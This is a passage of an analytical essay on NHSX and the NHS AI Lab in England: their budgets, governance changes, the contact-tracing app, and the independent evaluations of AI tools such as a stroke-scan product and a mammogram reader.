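| The remaining standards | A catalogue of standards and guidance on using the cloud for scans | Summer 2021 |
| More help for the least advanced trusts | Packages of skills and practical support | Summer 2021 |
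| A comparison of the costs and benefits of different record systems | An analysis of the main options | Summer 2021 |

The committee had also asked for realistic targets, and the government said the delivery plan would contain milestones. It reported that all ten sets of standards were now defined, which was progress since the audit. NHSX would rely on purchasing frameworks, standard contracts and guidance to get trusts to follow the standards. The government offered NHSX no new legal powers, and said that NHSX's work would also have to appear in other organisations' annual reports because it was "not a legal entity".

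### The contact-tracing app

In the spring of 2020 NHSX also built the first version of England's Covid contact-tracing app, meant to warn people who had been near somebody infected. The government planned to launch it that May and tested it on the Isle of Wight, but then dropped it for a version that used a framework from Google and Apple. NHS Test and Trace, the national testing and tracing service, had taken over the project by the time the new app came out in late September, four months late.

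NHSX put the cost of the first stage at £10.8 million. Of this, £4 million went on the abandoned version alone, £6 million on work that either version would have needed, and £0.8 million on early work with the Google and Apple technology. NHSX expected the second app to cost a further £25 million in 2020-21.

Gould told the Public Accounts Committee that the government had knowingly tried many risky things at the start of the pandemic. He said NHSX had begun work on its app before Google and Apple announced their framework, started a parallel project soon afterwards, and changed course because of its test results. He had helped to arrange the app's transfer to Test and Trace because he thought it belonged with the rest of the tracing programme. He said the new version would also have more features, such as letting people check in at a pub or restaurant by scanning a code.

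This is a reasonable defence of the £4 million, a small loss by the standards of that year, but a less convincing one of the delay, which mattered more in an epidemic. Gould also declined to estimate how many more contacts the app would trace, because that depended on how many people downloaded it.

The app is a poor test of NHSX's authority, because NHSX could release an app without persuading 227 trusts to replace their computers.

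### The Wade-Gery review

At the September hearing, all three witnesses had looked to a review by Laura Wade-Gery, a former retail executive, to sort out the boundaries between their organisations. The government published it in November 2021 as *Putting data, digital and tech at the heart of transforming the NHS*. Wade-Gery found that responsibilities across the central bodies were unclear, that people were duplicating work, and that having one body commission technology and another build it was causing problems. Hancock had created NHSX more than two years earlier to answer the same complaint.

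Wade-Gery nevertheless called NHSX "a very successful catalyst of change" and credited it with joining the powers of the department and NHS England, and with new services such as monitoring Covid patients at home. She objected to keeping technology separate because, if one organisation redesigns cancer care and another runs the computers, the technologists join after the important decisions have been made. NHSX had argued for bringing the two kinds of work together, so in her view its role as a separate body was "complete".

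I think the fairer reading of this is that NHSX won the argument about integration but never removed the division between those who set the strategy and those who built the systems. Another possible reading is that this was a polite way of closing a unit that had not worked.

Wade-Gery proposed that NHSX should become the strategy arm of a new Transformation Directorate in NHS England. NHS Digital would become NHS England's technology function, and the two would legally merge once Parliament had changed the law. Joint planning would replace formal commissioning between them. The strategy team would also remain the department's digital directorate, so ministers would still have a direct connection to it. But NHS England would have overall responsibility for carrying out the changes, and the department's day-to-day funding for NHS technology would pass through it.

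NHSX responded to speculation about its future in NHS England's *NHSX leading digital transformation (still)*, insisting that it was "thriving" and would remain a joint unit. The unit did not survive, although the double role did. At a later hearing in the UK Parliament, the committee's chair joked to Simon Bolton, then running NHS Digital, that NHSX had already been "absorbed into Borg—NHS England". NHS England also absorbed NHS Digital, which built the technology, in February 2023. It therefore gained both organisations, although Hancock had set out to take control of technology strategy away from it.

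### Back towards the minister

NHS England holds the functions that once belonged to NHSX and NHS Digital for now, but it may not keep them for long. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) would abolish NHS England and restructure the department. The bill began under Wes Streeting and was due to complete its remaining Commons stages on 7 and 8 September 2026, according to the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026). In September, the Institute for Government's *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026) raised the question of whether Streeting's successors would go through with it. In late October the Department of Health and Social Care was still revising its summary to reflect the latest proposals.

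Abolishing NHS England would give ministers more control than Hancock's first plan for NHSX would have. He had wanted the technology strategists inside the department, and the bill would remove the national body they had to share power with. The head of NHS technology would no longer answer to two organisations that might want different things.

Simplifying the centre still requires a plan, and in May 2025 the Public Accounts Committee criticised the government for announcing the abolition of NHS England without a clear plan for the cuts involved, according to WiredGov's *Abolishing NHS England with no clear plan for cuts left uncertain future*. Moving officials into the department would not replace any hospital's computers either. A Health Secretary with full control of the centre could set the standards and decide who received national money, but would still have to get hundreds of separate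 organisations to replace systems they had expected to keep for a decade or more.

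## What the AI Lab delivered, and whether AI money came too early

In 2019 even organisations that complained about basic IT welcomed the Lab's money. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy saw a "huge opportunity" in AI but said it was imperative that the government also pay for basic IT. Three quarters of NHS computers still ran Windows 7, which was months from losing support, and 2,300 ran Windows XP, which had lost it five years earlier. The society also wanted all staff who treat people in the community to have digital access to patient records.

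That September, Steventon, Deeny and two colleagues at the Health Foundation, a charity, gave the Lab a similar welcome in a BMJ editorial, *New AI laboratory for the NHS*. They pointed out that many clinicians relied on paper records and that local systems rarely communicated with each other, but they did not ask the government to fix all this before spending anything on AI. They wanted a national strategy that started from what patients and services needed, more investment in the NHS's 10,000 or so data analysts, and a real say for the public in how the NHS used its data. They warned that getting a tool to work in one place was "only half the battle", because redesigning care around it would take time and people, and the NHS was short of 100,000 staff.

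Hancock's critics mostly agreed with him that the NHS should invest in AI, but they doubted that the NHS would do enough of the duller work that AI depended on.

### What happened to the £250 million

The Lab had far less to spend than the £250 million Hancock announced. By March 2021 its approved cost over its whole life was £185.5 million, according to the health department's data on major projects (DHSC, 2021). The department described this as unchanged from the plan and did not explain the gap. The government's National AI Strategy, published that September, still gave the larger figure.

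The approved cost later fell to £160 million because, according to DHSC (2025), the department moved money to other priorities in a spending review. In May 2024 NHS England gave the total budget as £139 million, including £14.5 million for that year, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). The University of Edinburgh team that evaluated the Lab used a figure of £143.5 million. Its partner Arden & GEM, an NHS support organisation, explained in *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* that this was the original £250 million as revised after a spending review. The official figures suggest that the budget was reduced several times.

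The university has also published a figure of £170 million, without giving its source, in the Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*. These figures do not all measure the same thing, because the department's whole-life costs can include money from outside government. But all of them fall between just over half and about three quarters of the funding Hancock had promised.

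Most of the Lab's budget went on the AI Award. NHS England told Digital Health News that £113 million of the £139 million had gone into 83 Award projects. But DHSC's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2024), the contract for the evaluation, lists 86 projects, with £102 million spent and £123 million committed. On either count, the Lab was mainly a grant scheme, and the rest of the budget funded its work on data, ethics and regulation.

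### Grants, images and guidance

The Award sorted products by how close they were to everyday use. Phase 1 paid for design and feasibility testing, and phase 2 for further development and clinical validation. In phase 3 a hospital or other provider used the product with patients for the first time. Phase 4 put the most mature products into several sites and paid independent teams to evaluate them. More than 500 applicants entered the first round, and by September 2020 the Award had allocated £50 million to 42 technologies, according to NHS England's *The NHS AI Lab*.

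The Lab's imaging work began with the pandemic. In April 2020 it launched a national database of chest images from Covid patients. Within months the database held more than 29,000 images from 80 UK sites, which companies and researchers used to train algorithms. The Lab also planned to keep back a separate set of images, representative of the UK population, to test those algorithms. Developers had lacked this kind of independent test in 2019, but a database of Covid scans would not help a company whose software analysed mammograms.

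The ethics programme paid for research and practical trials, with a focus on health inequalities. In one project, researchers proposed that developers who wanted images from a planned national platform should first assess whom their product might harm. NHS England's *Algorithmic impact assessment* sets out the method. This requirement would have given the NHS more influence than the Code of Conduct did, because the NHS could refuse the data to a company that skipped the assessment.

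The Lab published a buyer's guide with ten questions for NHS organisations to consider before buying an AI product, and worked with regulators on joint advice for developers. Its "Skunkworks" team completed 20 small proof-of-concept projects before closing in 2022.

One of the government's August 2019 promises, that the Lab would inspect algorithms the NHS already used, seems to have disappeared. The department would not elaborate when reporters asked about it at the time, according to Digital Health News' *AI standards need to be created to protect patient safety, experts warn*. Joshi and Morley repeated the promise that October. But none of the Lab programmes that DHSC listed for the evaluators in 2024 included inspecting existing algorithms. The closest was a regulation programme that aimed, among other things, to improve the monitoring of products already on sale.

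The Award examined some algorithms closely, including a stroke product that several hospitals were already using. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* reports that some independent evaluators got accuracy results that differed from the company's own. That is a good argument for the wider inspection the government had promised, because the NHS was also using products whose makers, unlike the grant applicants, had not agreed to be examined.

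### Testing AI in ordinary hospitals

The Award commissioned independent evaluations of 13 phase 4 products. Only two teams planned randomised trials. The other 11 compared results before and after a site started using the software, sometimes also using a similar site without it as a comparison. NHS England defended this choice, saying that it let companies update their software during the study and that some hospitals already had the product and could not be randomised. But anything else that changes at the same time can look like an effect of the AI.

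The evaluators also joined late, after the companies had won the Award and decided where to install their products. This limited what anyone could measure. Suppliers led the projects, and some hospitals had little time or enthusiasm for them.

The team evaluating one chest-imaging tool planned a trial at eight sites, four with the software and four without. It recruited only two, which sent fewer images than expected, and feedback suggested that clinicians were not using the results to treat patients. The team gave up the trial and instead compared the software's output with past decisions. It also surveyed 60 clinicians about how they would use the tool, including what they would do if they disagreed with it.

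Basic IT caused some of the trouble. Systems varied so much between sites that evaluators needed months to understand the starting point, and some evaluators had too little to analyse because the data was poor. One trust planned to upgrade its patient record system during the study, which made it less able to take part and threatened to distort the results. This supports the critics of 2019, though it also shows that AI and basic IT could compete for the same people even when they had separate budgets.

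Steventon and colleagues had asked for a clearer focus on inequality and for public involvement. Some evaluators planned to check whether results varied with characteristics such as race or age, but they did not do so consistently. Only two of the 13 evaluations made differences between patient groups a main question. Several teams had hoped to interview patients whose diagnosis had involved AI, but because the software arrived late, some had to ask people how they would feel if AI were involved in their diagnosis.

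### The Edinburgh evaluation

The evaluation of the Lab as a whole ran from March to December 2024. The team read 1,021 documents, interviewed 85 people and observed 12 meetings and workshops. The interviewees included 22 NHS England staff, eight from the department and six former members of the Lab, so at least two fifths had worked for the organisations behind the programme. Most of the research was retrospective, and the team did not study in detail any hospitals that used the tools.

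The evaluation's independence was also limited. DHSC required the Lab's own team to approve the evaluation's plans and sign off its reports as satisfactory before paying for them. A health economist at Arden & GEM, itself part of the NHS, led the value-for-money work, according to the Usher Institute's *Independent mixed-methods evaluation of the NHS AI Lab*. None of this shows that anybody softened the findings, some of which are unflattering, but it is a reason to be a little wary of the warmer summaries.

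According to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025), the evaluators credited the Lab with "considerable progress" in supporting new products and learning how to introduce them. They also described digital change in health and care as "slow and uneven". Products were hard to spread beyond their first sites, partly because nobody was sure how the NHS should buy them. Hajar Mozaffar, one of the evaluators, thought the barriers came from poor coordination between policy, companies and hospitals, not from the technology.

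Some tools clearly affected care. One that examined lung scans changed clinicians' decisions in nearly 8% of cases involving nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Mozaffar wrote that in most of those cases the clinician would probably have dismissed the finding without the software. It particularly helped less experienced staff to follow national guidelines. The changes may not all have been improvements, however, because some of these patients may have had extra scans for harmless nodules.

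Cresswell and Taylor found in *Maximising the impact of artificial intelligence in health and care* that many of the most successful projects involved clinicians who knew the existing service well, and improved that service without radically redesigning it. Yet they also found the biggest benefits where AI helped to transform a service instead of automating a task. Timing helps to reconcile these findings, because teams could measure the results of modest improvements within a few years, while many of the more ambitious projects ran out of time to demonstrate their value.

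Many project teams had also failed to record how a service performed before it began using AI. Without that baseline, Cresswell and Taylor could draw few firm conclusions about impact or return on investment. In March 2024, when the Lab was nearly five years old, DHSC still recorded its monetised benefits as zero because nobody had yet valued them.

### The £44 million saving

The evaluators' most impressive figure was for a tool that helped clinicians make urgent treatment decisions. Arden & GEM estimated that it saved over £44 million across 150,000 patients, or about £290 a patient. The project cost £1.25 million, so the estimated saving was about £35 for every £1 spent. Cresswell and Taylor gave the same figures, but neither article names the tool or explains the calculation.

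The description fits e-Stroke, the only stroke product among the 13. Brainomix's software analyses brain scans and helps doctors decide how to treat a stroke, including whether to remove a clot from the brain by mechanical thrombectomy. If this is the tool, the Award's own evaluation was much more cautious, putting the financial benefit at only 1.25 to 1.4 times the cost of implementation, according to Brainomix's *Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley (previously Oxford AHSN) final evaluation report*.

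The two estimates may count different patients, periods and costs. The £1.25 million is the cost of a project and may not include everything hospitals spend on using the software. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software would do better to rely on the lower ratio, which at least compares the benefit with the cost of putting it to use.

Any estimate of this kind also depends on how many patients had a thrombectomy because of the software. Mozaffar reported an average thrombectomy rate of 5.7% at the sites with AI, against 3.6% nationally. Those sites might already have had higher rates before they used the software, so it may not account for the whole difference. An interim report for the Award could not establish whether the software had raised the rate or thrombectomy was becoming more common everywhere.

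A later study in The Lancet Digital Health included the missing starting rates. At 26 hospitals with the software, the thrombectomy rate rose from 2.3% to 4.6%, according to a news report, *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients*. At hospitals without it, the rate rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. The hospitals with the software started with a higher rate, and rates were rising nationally, but theirs rose faster.

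If 150,000 patients went to hospitals like these 26, the rise of 2.3 percentage points would mean about 3,450 extra thrombectomies. But the rate also rose by one point at hospitals without the software. Subtracting that leaves 1.3 points, or about 1,950 procedures, which would reduce any saving based on the extra procedures by more than two fifths. Even the smaller number might be too high, because the hospitals were not chosen at random and the keenest stroke teams may have adopted the software first.

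The stroke tool probably helped patients, although £35 for every £1 is not a reliable guide to what other hospitals would gain. Some of the benefit may not have come from AI, because the product also let radiologists view scans remotely. The Award's evaluators had to use interviews to separate the algorithm's effect from that of sharing images. Sharing images between hospitals is close to what Hancock's critics meant by basic IT.

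### The second reader

Kheiron's Mia, the mammogram reader that Joshi and Morley described in 2019, also reached phase 4 of the Award. It was still meant to replace the second human reader, and a team at King's Technology Evaluation Centre was to evaluate whether it could. NHS England described the project in its review of the Award but gave no results for Mia.

The Award's evaluators did clarify the choice facing breast screening. A hospital can use cancer-detecting software in place of a human reader, or run it after the human readers have finished, as an extra check. Replacing a reader saves scarce radiologists' time, but the software must be as good as the person it replaces. An extra check may catch cancers that both readers missed, but it saves no time and gives somebody more images to review. Evidence for one use does not automatically support the other. A hospital that is short of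 radiologists mostly needs software that replaces a reader, which is the riskier use.

### Should the basics have come first?

Cresswell and Williams (2026) give the fullest answer in *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. They compared the Lab with the National Programme for IT and the Global Digital Exemplars, a £302 million scheme that paid advanced hospitals to improve their systems and teach others. They had helped to evaluate all three, and drew on 1,079 interviews over 15 years.

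Cresswell and Williams found that AI tools depended heavily on local systems and data, many of which were not fit for purpose. Ministers' announcements had also created pressure for quick results. Outcomes would take longer, so managers measured what they could, such as money spent. One policymaker complained that people wanted to measure something and "don't really care what it is".

They also thought the Lab lacked the central coordination that had given both earlier programmes a clearer direction. This is an awkward finding for Hancock, who had created NHSX to provide that coordination. The Accelerated Access Collaborative, rather than NHSX, ran the Lab's largest scheme, the Award, until 2023, by which time NHSX no longer existed.

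Cresswell and Williams therefore proposed that future spending go first to infrastructure, then to shared learning, then to innovation. The evidence for the second step is quite good. One clinical leader in the exemplar scheme said their hospital had done in one year what a partner hospital had taken five years to develop. The case for the whole sequence is weaker, because none of the three programmes followed it. The National Programme put infrastructure first and went badly wrong, so starting with infrastructure is not enough.

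The same paper contains a point in Hancock's favour. Patient record systems take many years to pay off because a whole hospital has to change how it works. Many of the Lab's tools could bring benefits sooner, often by automating a particular task. It would have been wasteful to hold back a useful stroke tool until every trust had good records. But the quick benefits came mainly from the narrower tools, and ministers had promised much more.

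The proposed order also makes more sense for a single hospital than for the whole country. Cresswell and Williams wanted the most digitally advanced hospitals to test new technology while the centre helped the others to catch up. This is fairly close to Hancock's view that the NHS did not have to choose between AI and the basics. But patients at the best-equipped hospitals would benefit first, and Hancock had wanted technology to help the whole NHS.

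Moving the Lab's money to basic IT would probably have achieved little. Even the full £250 million was about 3% of the £8.1 billion that national bodies expected digital transformation to cost. By 2024 the government had a separate programme to give every trust a working patient record system, with an approved cost of almost £2 billion. According to DHSC, that programme planned to spend £738.5 million in 2023-24 but expected to spend only £470.8 million. This expected underspend was more than Hancock had promised the Lab in total. Trusts also needed time and skilled staff, and AI projects used some of both.

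On this evidence, 2019 was a reasonable time to start testing medical AI but too early to expect it to spread across the NHS. The government has since become more ambitious. Its AI Diagnostic Fund has been helping 12 NHS networks introduce AI for chest scans and X-rays. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, a paper from the fund's evaluation, said evidence was still limited on how such tools worked in practice and whether they were worth the cost. The government has also announced £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every trust in England by 2029, Digital Health News reported. That will include the trusts with the weakest IT, where the objections raised in 2019 are most likely to be correct.
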